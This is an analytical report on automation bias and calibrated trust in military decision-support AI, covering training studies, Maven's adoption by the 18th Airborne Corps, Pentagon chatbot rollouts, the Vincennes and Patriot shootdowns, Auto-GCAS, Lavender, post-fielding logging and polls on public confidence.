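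Training can mean a general course on AI, instruction on one system, or practice in which the system makes mistakes. The military studies described so far did not randomly assign soldiers to training or no training, so they can't show how training affects reliance. The better trials used simulators of aircraft, combat and industrial plants, but they were small or used students.

### General AI literacy

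General courses explain how AI systems work and how they tend to fail. The idea that they reduce automation bias is still largely an assumption. Kahn and colleagues suggest that other parts of the military might learn from West Point's educational model, but the cadets they studied were not randomly assigned to West Point. In the nine-country survey, people with a little AI background followed AI advice more readily than people with almost none. A short course could therefore make beginners rely on AI more without making them better at judging it.

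Lessons about automation bias itself have better support. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues gave students simulated flight tasks, some alone and some in pairs, and taught some of them about automation bias. The lesson reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. A similar lesson might teach the analyst to question a mark on a truck, but not to notice a launcher that the software left unmarked. The pairs made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, so adding a second analyst may not help much either.

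Courses that aim to make people enthusiastic about AI could make them less likely to correct its mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and people with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer. The finding about attitudes is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that enthusiasm makes people careless.

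### Instruction on a particular system

Training on a specific system can include facts that a general course cannot, such as how often the current version is right. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands gave 24 people a simulated aid for telling friendly soldiers from hostile ones. The aid recognised friendly transponders, so an "unknown" reply could mean an enemy or a friend whose transponder had failed. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and told half the participants how reliable it was. Those participants adjusted their reliance to the aid's reliability better than the others did.

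Explaining why a system fails has mixed effects. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) asked students to look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, students distrusted it even when it was reliable. Students who had learned why it might make mistakes trusted it and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

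Instructors should therefore teach both what causes errors and how often they occur. Analysts using the launcher-detection software, for example, would learn that tarpaulins cause it to make mistakes and that only 60 per cent of its high-confidence marks on covered vehicles were correct. An analyst who learns only about the tarpaulins might feel well informed and still accept too many of those marks.

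### Practice in which the system fails

Experiencing an automated aid's failure seems to affect how people use it more than being told it can fail. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, half of them saw the aid make a few wrong diagnoses, while the rest were only told that it could. The first group later checked more of the information behind the aid's advice, but still not everything they should have. The experiment was too small to reliably estimate how many wrong diagnoses the extra checking would catch.

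Trainers can't leave such failures to chance. If a tool is wrong once in 100 outputs, a trainee who works through 50 practice cases has only about a 40 per cent chance of seeing an error. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 300 cases. Adding extra errors is quicker, but trainees may then conclude that the tool is much worse than it is, as the students looking for camouflaged soldiers did. Trainers can reduce this risk by telling trainees the real error rate afterwards and explaining why each failure happened.

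The practice errors should include missed targets as well as false marks, since lessons about bias did not reduce errors of omission in the flight simulator. For example, a trainer could remove the software's mark from a visible launcher and see whether the analyst reports it. To find out whether this practice would reduce omissions in real work, researchers could give half of a group of analysts several hours of it and the other half the same amount of ordinary practice, then test both groups a month later.

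Users also need to be good at the job itself. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of medical image analysis, cites an earlier finding that less experienced physicians were more likely to change a diagnosis when software disagreed with it. Deferring may be sensible if the software is better than they are, but it leaves them less able to catch its mistakes. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), automation bias was weak or absent in studies of experts doing realistic tasks. The strongest evidence of bias came mainly from studies of online workers with no stake in the result. Because these were separate studies, the differences could reflect skill, motivation or the tasks.

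### How the 18th Airborne Corps adopted Maven

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, is the most detailed public account of a unit adopting a decision-support system. It draws on interviews with soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and on observation of one of the corps' exercises.

When the Pentagon set up the Maven project in 2017, the Army first assigned a military intelligence brigade to work with it. Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine in charge, wanted to connect intelligence more closely with operations. The 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, was willing to work with him. In 2020 its commander, General Michael Kurilla, told his staff that he wanted the Army's first "AI-enabled Corps", according to C4ISRNET. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan led the effort to fit the Maven Smart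 System to the corps' artillery.

The corps did this through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to MeriTalk (2024), the series began as an artillery exercise in which AI searched wide-area surveillance for possible targets and soldiers passed them digitally to a firing unit. Soldiers started with basic simulations and worked up to firing live rounds at practice targets. Each time, they rehearsed the whole process, including identifying targets, removing unlawful ones, setting priorities and choosing who would fire. They therefore learned the software as part of their normal procedures and chain of command.

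Developers changed the software between exercises, in 90-day cycles of building, testing, collecting feedback and releasing a new version. The cycles matched the exercise calendar, so each exercise quickly showed whether the latest changes worked. O'Callaghan could set goals for a cycle instead of fixed requirements, and the corps could change its procedures at the same time. At least 21 companies took part, and the main contractor could add or drop them quickly. Sometimes several worked on the same task so that the programme could compare their approaches. A separate company ran continuous testing.

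Company engineers sat beside soldiers and marines during exercises, teaching them the system and noting which features helped or annoyed them. Some engineers went with the corps on deployments abroad. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, they worked with the developers to improve it.

Some soldiers thought at first that AI was no use for artillery, and one said it didn't work. Probasco reports that experience overcame this resistance. Operators later switched algorithms off when they noticed a drop in accuracy, which Probasco suggests could count as "justified skepticism". This is the best sign of calibrated trust in the case, because these soldiers had accepted the system overall but still rejected the parts that performed badly. But Probasco doesn't report how often they did this, how often they were right, or how many failing algorithms they left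 on.

### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known claim about the exercises is that the corps's targeting cell, with about 20 people, matched the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The earlier cell handled urgent targets, and Probasco says it is widely viewed as the most efficient in US military history.

Probasco compares the cells' efficiency but does not define the measure, say how many targets each cell handled, or give figures for wrong identifications, missed targets or civilian harm. The 2,000 people worked in a war, while the 20 worked in exercises, where organisers choose the targets and nobody dies because of a mistake. It is unclear whether the 20 include the engineers, testers and remote analysts whose work the cell depended on. The claim is good evidence that software can save a lot of staff work, but not that the smaller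 cell made equally good decisions.

The corps' deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, said in 2024 that soldiers could pass a target digitally in under a minute, C4ISRNET reports. Army leaders hoped that firing units could eventually choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour. If a 20-person cell had to make all those decisions, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, or 36 seconds if two people had to look at every target. But Cogbill gave the system as a whole a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

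The case can't show which factor explains the corps's success, because unusually committed leaders, flexible contracts, good engineers and frequent exercises were all present at once. Probasco also chose the corps as a success, with no similar unit for comparison, and some of the people interviewed had a stake in the system's reputation. Still, the exercises repeatedly let soldiers see the software fail and get an explanation from someone who could fix it, which is close to what the laboratory trials suggest would help.

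Frequent updates make training harder. If a system is updated every 90 days, a soldier in a two-year post would work with about eight versions, and some of what they learned about the first version's weaknesses would soon be out of date. Engineers working alongside soldiers could explain each change, but most units don't have them.

### The Pentagon's chatbots

The Pentagon introduced general-purpose chatbots to its whole workforce at once. On 9 December 2025, in a memorandum to all personnel, Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, a platform that started with Google's Gemini. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) lists writing documents and research among the platform's uses. Hegseth told every member of the department to log in, learn the tool and use it daily, adding that "it should be your teammate", according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT,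 Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

Use of GenAI.mil grew quickly. The Pentagon had about 80,000 users of generative AI before the platform launched and 1.5 million by June 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2026). By September, 1.7 million of its roughly 3 million personnel had used the platform, and about 500,000 used it nearly every day, according to a senior official (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*). The same week, another official said the platform had drawn more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The 1.7 million figure may have been out of date, since Fortune (2026) had already reported it at the start of the month.

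Much of this use is office work, where a mistake may only waste time. But officials told Harper's conference audience that they would also put the most advanced models on secret and top-secret networks, where staff write intelligence assessments and operational plans. Habits formed while drafting memos, such as skimming an answer and pasting it in, could carry over to that work.

Training has not kept up with the rollout. DefenseScoop reported that, around the launch, users and experts warned that the Department of War seemed to lack rigorous training and evaluation. The department offered free sessions "designed to build confidence in using AI", but building confidence is different from calibrating trust, because some users may already be too confident. In November 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) described plans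 for cybersecurity staff. A year after the launch, the department was still creating "very basic" required training, according to *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026).

The U.S. Marine Corps moved sooner. Its *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026), an order from May, requires every active-duty and reserve Marine to take a one-time online course of about 45 minutes by the end of the year. The course aims for awareness more than technical expertise, and its stated goal is to motivate Marines to keep experimenting with AI tools, in a "risk-informed" way, to work faster. The order does not mention over-reliance, though the course itself may cover it. More advanced courses are due in the 2027 fiscal year. Because so many Marines must take the basic course, the corps could easily have tested it by giving it to some units a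 few months before others and comparing how well the two groups caught a chatbot's mistakes.

*The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), a Defense One story published by Washington Technology, reports wider gaps described by two unnamed officials who worked on these deployments. A former senior military official who had helped deploy AI in combat said that, in the rush, measures to keep users sharp and monitor AI's effects on them may not have been put in place. The official also guessed that AI companies had at most one or two people on site to help users. An Anthropic official said the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists and could not see how the military used its tools. These remarks are a reason to look for such gaps, but they don't show how common they are.

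GAO's findings support part of this account. The Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its responsible-AI plan by April 2026, and the council that coordinates them did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials said they had been busy with other priorities, including guidance on generative AI.

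### Orders, rank and blame

Training teaches people how to handle a recommendation, but commanders decide the consequences of following that training. Subordinates who are ordered to use a tool every day learn that they need an excuse not to use it. The Korean survey of an army command system found that institutional pressure strongly affected how groups took up the software, and the same pressure could make people accept its output. A junior analyst may find it especially hard to reject a recommendation from software that a general has praised. The flight-simulator study paired students of equal standing, so it did not test the effect of rank.

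Pressure to use targeting software also grows during a war. The former official in Washington Technology said that after about two weeks commanders have worked through their prepared target lists and start demanding new ones. Software that supplies targets quickly is then hard to refuse, even if the analysts who use it have doubts.

Fear of blame can lead operators to follow the software too often or too rarely. If a bad strike is counted as ten times as harmful as a missed target, an operator should follow a recommendation only when it is more than 91 per cent likely to be right. But if the unit punishes both mistakes equally, operators protect themselves best by following any recommendation that is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. If the unit accepts "the software recommended it" as an excuse, that threshold falls further. In a unit that investigates every bad strike but never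 asks about missed targets, operators may reject good advice to protect themselves.

Commanders can change these incentives by choosing what to hold people responsible for. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that participants in a flight simulator made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Asking only how many targets the cell processed, or how many staff logged in, would not create this kind of accountability.

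Balis and O'Neill think armed forces also have to change their headquarters. They argue that today's forces are organised much like the professional armies that came after Napoleon, with too many people doing tasks that technology can do better and faster. In their view, adding AI to these structures would waste much of its value. They want forces to reconsider the size, location and membership of headquarters, along with training and careers, and to test alternatives in exercises. They also want commanders to understand AI well enough to work with it and challenge it.

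The 18th Airborne Corps' small targeting cell shows what such a change might look like, but Balis and O'Neill did not test their argument by comparing different headquarters. A smaller staff has fewer people to check the software or do the job when it fails. If a headquarters cuts its analysts because the software works well, it may be unable to switch the software off later, even if nobody trusts it any more. It would be safer to test the smaller staff first, in an exercise in which the software fails halfway through.

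### A sequence for a unit

The steps below combine ideas from the laboratory trials and the 18th Airborne Corps. The sequence as a whole is a proposal.

| Step | What the unit does | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set a baseline | Chooses the decision the system will support and measures how well people make it alone | Nobody can say what the system should improve |
| 2. Teach the system | Explains this version's accuracy in each condition, the causes of its errors and where nobody has tested it | Users quote one accuracy figure for every condition |
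| 3. Practise failures | Includes false marks and missed targets, then explains them and gives the real error rate | Users catch false marks but overlook missed targets, or start rejecting good advice too |
| 4. Exercise the whole chain | Runs the system at a realistic pace with everyone from the analyst to the approving commander, and with developers present | People at each level assume that someone else has checked |
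| 5. Start with limited use | Checks samples of outputs and lets operators switch the system off without asking permission | Rejections fall to almost zero, or people quietly stop using the system and report no faults |
| 6. Repeat after updates | Teaches what has changed, retests users and has them do some work without the system | Users don't know which version they have, or their unaided work gets worse |

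Users may reject fewer recommendations because the software has improved or because they are checking it less carefully. The unit can find out which by including wrong recommendations in its exercises and counting how many of them users reject. It should never do this in live operations, where a planted error could lead to a strike.

One person's results won't be precise. If an analyst rejects 12 of 20 planted errors, their true rejection rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 per cent. Ten similar analysts who together reject 120 of 200 would narrow the range to about 53 to 67 per cent, provided their decisions are independent. The commander should decide before the exercise what rate would be too low to continue using the system, because it will be harder to withdraw once the unit depends on it.

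## How trust holds up in operations and after failures

Even well-trained users may trust a system differently in combat, when they are tired, frightened or short of time. Official investigators have published detailed accounts of two failures by air-defence crews, in 1988 and 2003, before the current generation of AI. Most public information about AI in recent wars comes from press reports, which contain much less about what users saw and checked.

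### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. About seven minutes later the crew shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. One of the ship's two guns was out of action, and the ship was turning sharply to keep the other pointed at the boats.

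The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft but could not identify their type, as Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out when he reviewed the investigation. The official record therefore doesn't support the account by Kahn and colleagues that the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis. But the crew did have data on their consoles that contradicted what they believed.

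| | What crew members reported or recalled | What the ship's system recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder code | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters | Only a code of the kind civilian aircraft use |
| Height just before firing | About 7,800 feet, descending | More than 12,000 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | About 380 knots |

The military code came from a device that sends queries to aircraft transponders. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the device's range setting did not follow the aircraft automatically, so the device kept querying the area around the airport. The reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, and in this respect the crew relied too much on the device.

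The error about height was different. A petty officer repeatedly announced that the aircraft was descending, although his own console should have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of a threat unconsciously distorts information to fit it. The officer who advised the captain on air threats could have checked the height on his own console, but he passed the reports on because he trusted the people making them. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told investigators. The captain in turn trusted him. Another officer jumped up and said that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgment.

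*The Vicennes incident* considers another possibility, that the crew confused two computer-assigned track numbers. The airliner was first track 4474 and then track 4131. About two minutes before the launch, one operator called up 4474 and got a different aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Its speed was very close to the one the crew reported for the airliner, but its height at the time, 11,900 feet, matches their report less well.

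The ship's large screens could not show aircraft altitude in real time, so the investigators asked the Navy to consider adding it, and to make the transponder device follow the selected aircraft. They suggested missile exercises in which some drones fly like airliners. They also wanted a stronger air-warfare coordinator, a post that an inexperienced officer had filled that day.

It is uncertain how much the false height mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, while Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive. The original investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had used only the combat system's information. All three were judging their own service or command and defended the captain's decision, so their opinions about blame deserve more caution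 than the recorded data.

### Patriot, 2003

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. In a separate accident, the system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

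The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists many contributing causes. The criteria for recognising a missile were very broad because they covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery had not loaded one set of identification codes. Some of its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the Patriot crew could not see the wider air picture. They had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms.

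*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

Patriot's procedures did not suit the war in Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that the system's operation was largely automatic, as it would need to be in a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot shot down two aircraft, about one per 20,000 sorties, but real targets were so rare that these two made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units. Crews therefore had good reason to doubt a missile warning, though in a mass attack they would have been right to act on it at once.

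More caution would also have risked letting missiles through. The board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles engaged caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. It still recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to make that possible.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army did not pass this on to crews in training. Crews practised routine drills and took their skill at these as proof that they were ready for combat. Hawley, an Army researcher whose team studied the accidents for the general in charge of air-defence training, calls the result automation bias but cautions against blaming the operators. Over 25 years their job had changed from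 operating the system to supervising it, while training and staffing had hardly changed.

Telling crews to trust the machine more might have saved the airliner, because the ship's computer had the correct height, but it would have made the Patriot accidents more likely. Telling them to check before firing would have helped the Vincennes crew more, because they could have corrected the height by glancing at a console. The isolated Patriot crew had little to check against, and their best option was to wait while what looked like a missile came closer. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* traces the problem to users, technical design and organisations, and all three contributed to both disasters.

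### The F-16's collision-avoidance system

F-16 pilots have come to trust the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, which takes control when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, for instance because the pilot has passed out or become disoriented. It levels the wings, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. Pilots can switch it off, so it protects only those willing to leave it on.

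This possibility shaped the design. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that the designers ranked avoiding a collision, the system's purpose, third, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. The ranking makes sense because a system that interrupts missions may be switched off, and then it can't prevent crashes.

To find out when a takeover would annoy pilots, the developers had them fly towards terrain and pull up at the last moment they found comfortable. Pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The "nuisance budget" was the time between that moment and the last moment when recovery was possible. The system could take over within that time without seeming premature.

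Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms did most to build their trust in the system. Pilots also trusted it more because they had seen it work reliably in tests and because it used the recovery manoeuvre that pilots learn. Two arrows on the pilot's display move together as a takeover approaches, which lets pilots anticipate it. The researchers saw a risk that pilots could use the arrows to fly closer to the ground than before.

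*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, by Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), followed the system's use in operational squadrons. In the first year, pilots generally trusted it appropriately, and their trust grew as they heard of lives it had saved. They kept a healthy scepticism and tended to attribute faults to hardware. An activation did not damage a pilot's reputation, which matters because embarrassed pilots might switch the system off. The pilots' accounts also suggested that the arrows could change how they flew in operations, a concern raised in the earlier study.

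The first save came in Syria, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lyons works for this laboratory, which describes the system as its own. Neither study compared F-16 pilots with a similar group who had a different design. The interviews are good evidence of what pilots valued, but weaker evidence of how much each feature raised their trust.

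Targeting software is harder to judge from experience than Auto-GCAS, partly because enemies may try to deceive it. A pilot who wakes up climbing away from a mountain knows that Auto-GCAS was right, but an analyst who forwards a targeting recommendation may never learn whether it was correct. Analysts can therefore use the software for years and still have little evidence about whether they should trust it. If armed forces want trust to grow from performance, as it did among F-16 pilots, they have to find out the results and tell the analysts.

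### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that they had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender marked as a militant, although they knew it was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Kahn and colleagues, citing later press reporting, think the account of decisions within seconds is probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They make this point in a footnote and do not investigate the dispute themselves.

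Short reviews and permissive commanders may both be part of the explanation, but they call for different remedies. If commanders knowingly accept an error rate of 10 per cent, about 100 of every 1,000 people approved as targets will be wrongly identified, even if every officer follows the rules perfectly. The officers may know how often the software is wrong, and so not trust it too much, but still carry out a policy that tolerates its errors. In that case, a stricter threshold would change far more than training officers to resist automation bias, which would have very little effect.

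Orders to work fast also make trust hard to judge, because an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds may trust the software completely or not at all. An exercise could separate the effects of pace and trust by giving the same officers similar recommendations, some of them wrong, with 20 seconds for each in one session and five minutes in another. If the officers catch far more errors with five minutes, the faster pace is causing them to miss errors. If they catch few in either session, they may trust the software too much or lack the information to question it. The Israeli targeting experiment did not include pressure from a commander demanding targets.

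### Maven in the 2026 war with Iran

US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System extensively against Iran. According to Kahn and colleagues, it gave senior commanders information in minutes that had previously taken hours or days to reach them. Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* puts the number of targets struck in the first 24 hours at about 1,000.

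That is one target every 86 seconds, but the rate doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing each one. Many people may have worked in parallel, and armed forces prepare target lists before a war starts. Once those lists run out, staff have to find and check new targets while the fighting continues. Review times from that period would be better evidence of AI's effect than the number of strikes on the first day.

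A US strike on a girls' school in southern Iran killed at least 157 people, most of them students. Public attention soon turned to AI, but Marijan notes that later reporting suggests outdated intelligence was the likely cause. Misplaced trust in software could still have played a part. Software can process an old record correctly and present it alongside new ones, and a hurried user may assume that somebody has checked it. To find out whether this happened, investigators would need to know how old the information was, whether the display showed its age, and who had the time and authority to object. Neither Marijan nor Kahn and colleagues cite an official inquiry that answers these questions.

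Marijan also describes an investigation by The Independent and the monitoring group Airwars into a 2024 strike in which US forces in Iraq killed a student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, who was 20. He is the first publicly known victim of an airstrike in which officials have acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. The acknowledgement doesn't show that the AI made a mistake or that anyone relied on it too much.

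### Trust after an error

People can lose too much trust in a system after it makes a mistake, as the students who used an aid to look for camouflaged soldiers did. Explaining why the aid failed raised trust whether or not that trust was warranted, so an explanation can restore a user's trust even when the system has not been fixed.

Distrust of one machine may not spread to others. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes a study in which fighter pilots worked with several drones, one of which was unreliable. The researchers found no evidence that the unreliable drone made pilots think worse of the others, though it did add to their mental workload. Lyons, one of the researchers, cautioned that this single study needed replication. Distrust should sometimes spread, because if all the drones run the same software, a fault in one is a reason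 to suspect the rest.

Trust also varies without a serious failure. Wang (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights between 2021 and 2023 of an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. Wang links changes in the conditions that trust depends on to changes in people's behaviour and in how much trust they needed before relying on the aircraft. A single questionnaire at the end of training would miss these changes.

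How far trust should fall after an error depends on whether the errors have a pattern. In an invented case, 190 of the launcher-detection software's last 200 marks were correct, and the next one is wrong. Its record drops from 95 to 94.5 per cent, so an analyst who switches it off is overreacting. But if 8 of the 11 errors came from 20 marks on covered vehicles, the software was wrong on 40 per cent of those and less than 2 per cent of the rest. The analyst should then trust it much less on covered vehicles and about as much as before on everything else.

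The developers might respond with a new version. If its true error rate on covered vehicles were still 40 per cent, it would have about an 8 per cent chance of getting five in a row right and a 0.6 per cent chance of getting ten. Ten correct marks in a row would therefore be strong evidence that the new version is better, but weak evidence that it is good, because a system that is wrong a quarter of the time still has about a 6 per cent chance of getting ten right. Trust should return in stages, starting with cases in which another source can catch a mistake.

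The F-16 pilots' habit of blaming hardware shows how a pilot's explanation for a failure can protect trust in the software. Pilots have no reason to doubt the software if a sensor failed, but if the software was at fault, blaming the hardware leaves them exposed to the next failure. Maintenance staff need to look for the cause and tell users what it was, or that they couldn't determine it.

### What to log after fielding

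Investigators could reconstruct the Vincennes disaster because the ship had recorded its radar data and what operators did at their consoles. They would otherwise have relied on witnesses' memories, and several witnesses were sincerely mistaken. One supervisor gave the airliner's altitude as 7,800 feet, but that was its altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as it was falling.

Forces that use AI advice need comparable records and should examine them before a disaster as well as after one. Marijan wants operators, commanders and legal advisers to document their decisions in a form that independent reviewers can use. The records below would help a unit notice when its users' trust no longer matches the system's performance.

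| What to record | A change worth investigating | A possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides, with the reason for each | Users almost stop rejecting advice, or suddenly reject much more | The software has improved, or the unit has a harder mission |
| Review time and the number of cases waiting | Reviews get shorter, especially where civilians are at risk | Users have become more skilled |
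| Outcomes for a random sample, including rejected advice and targets the software missed | Users accept more wrong advice or reject more right advice | The sample happens to contain harder cases |
| Changes to the model, its data and its confidence thresholds | Errors rise soon after a change | The enemy changed its methods in the same week |
| What the user saw, including the age of the source data | Users approve cases based on old information | Someone confirmed the information by another route |

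A unit has to combine these records, because any one of them can look normal while performance gets worse. In this invented example, users reject the same number of recommendations in both months.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 100 |
| Recommendations rejected | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 | 60 |

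The override rate is 8 per cent in both months, but six times as many errors get through in June. The difference is visible only in the outcomes, which are the hardest item to collect. Units tend to learn more about the targets they strike than about the ones they reject, so someone has to check a sample of rejected recommendations later against another source. Where nobody can establish the truth, the log should record the outcome as unknown, because counting such cases as correct would make the software look better the more of them there were.

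Commanders can also make the records unreliable by using them to judge individuals. If they criticise analysts for slow reviews, the analysts will hurry, and if they demand a minimum review time, some analysts will leave a case open on the screen while doing something else. Operators are more likely to give honest reasons for an override if the people who study the logs are looking for faults in the system and have no say in the operators' promotion. The people studying the logs also need the authority to suspend a model or restore an earlier version, since a unit under pressure for new targets has a strong reason to keep using its current model.

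## How to measure public confidence in military AI

Members of the public don't see a unit's error logs, and very few have used a military AI system. Their confidence in such systems depends on the news and on their opinions of AI in general and of the people in charge. Pollsters measure this confidence with short questions, and polls that seem to conflict have often asked about different things.

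### Support, acceptance and trust

Polls on military AI measure at least four attitudes. Support means wanting the military to use AI for some purpose. Acceptance is weaker, and pollsters measure it by asking how appropriate a use is. Trust in the technology means expecting AI to perform well or behave properly, and trust in the institution means expecting the military or government to use it well. Members of the public can hold one of these attitudes without another, like the officers who supported AI they didn't trust. For example, someone might think AI targeting works but not want the present government to have it.

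These attitudes diverged in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 American adults conducted between 19 and 23 March. In it, 36 per cent supported the military using AI to select targets and 51 per cent opposed it. Respondents were about evenly split on military use of AI in surveillance "for security purposes", with 45 per cent in favour and 44 per cent against, a difference within the margin of error of 3.3 points. Only 21 per cent thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, so at least 15 per cent supported AI target selection without trusting AI's information to that degree.

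| Group | Trust AI's information most or almost all of the time | Support AI target selection | Oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born 1997–2008 | 26% | 24% | 69% |
| Born 1981–1996 | 25% | 27% | 60% |
| Born 1965–1980 | 21% | 42% | 47% |
| Born 1946–1964 | 15% | 49% | 40% |
| Born 1928–1945 | 6% | 47% | 32% |
| Republicans | 19% | 56% | 27% |
| Democrats | 20% | 20% | 72% |

The youngest adults trusted AI's information most and supported AI targeting least. Republicans and Democrats trusted the information about equally, but their support for AI targeting differed by 36 points. An associate dean at Quinnipiac attributed the opposition to doubts about AI and about who develops and controls it. Doubts about AI's accuracy can't explain the party gap. Opinions of the administration in charge of the military or attitudes to military force might explain it, but the poll tested neither.

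More recent polls measure trust in the technology and trust in the military separately. In a July poll, YouGov (2026) found that 73 per cent of American adult citizens did not trust AI to make ethical decisions and 11 per cent did. The question was general, and people may disagree about whether software that recommends a target is making an ethical decision.

The Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026), carried out just after the November midterm elections, found confidence in the military at its lowest since the survey began. Seck's *America's trust in its military at 8-year low, survey shows* (2026) reports that the share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence fell from 70 per cent in 2018 to 41 per cent. Support for military AI doesn't always fall when confidence in the military does. Liberty Nation's *Five Take Aways From the Reagan National Defense Survey*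 reports that 27 per cent of respondents to the institute's 2025 survey thought more AI in military systems was a good idea, up from 20 per cent in 2023, although confidence in the military was 21 points lower than in 2018.

### Five questions to ask of a poll

Before relying on a poll about military AI, a reader should find out which use the question covers, who controls the system, whom the military would use it against, who paid for the poll, and how many people had no opinion.

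Public support for a military use of AI can depend on whether the military would only research it or also deploy it. In an online poll of 1,976 American adults in February, ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, found that 49 per cent supported researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, while 21 per cent favoured deployment. If the poll had only let people support or oppose such weapons, that 49 per cent would have had to choose one or the other.

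Control can mean a person's control over the machine or a government's control over the whole system. Quinnipiac asked about AI selecting targets without specifying whether a person approves each one. One respondent may have imagined an officer reviewing a list, while another may have imagined a drone selecting targets without human approval, but the poll counts their answers together.

Quinnipiac's question on surveillance did not specify whether the military would be watching a foreign army or Americans. A March poll for ARI (2026), an advocacy group that favours safeguards on AI, used a single question to ask whether the military should adopt safeguards against both domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Someone worried about only one of the two would probably still answer yes.

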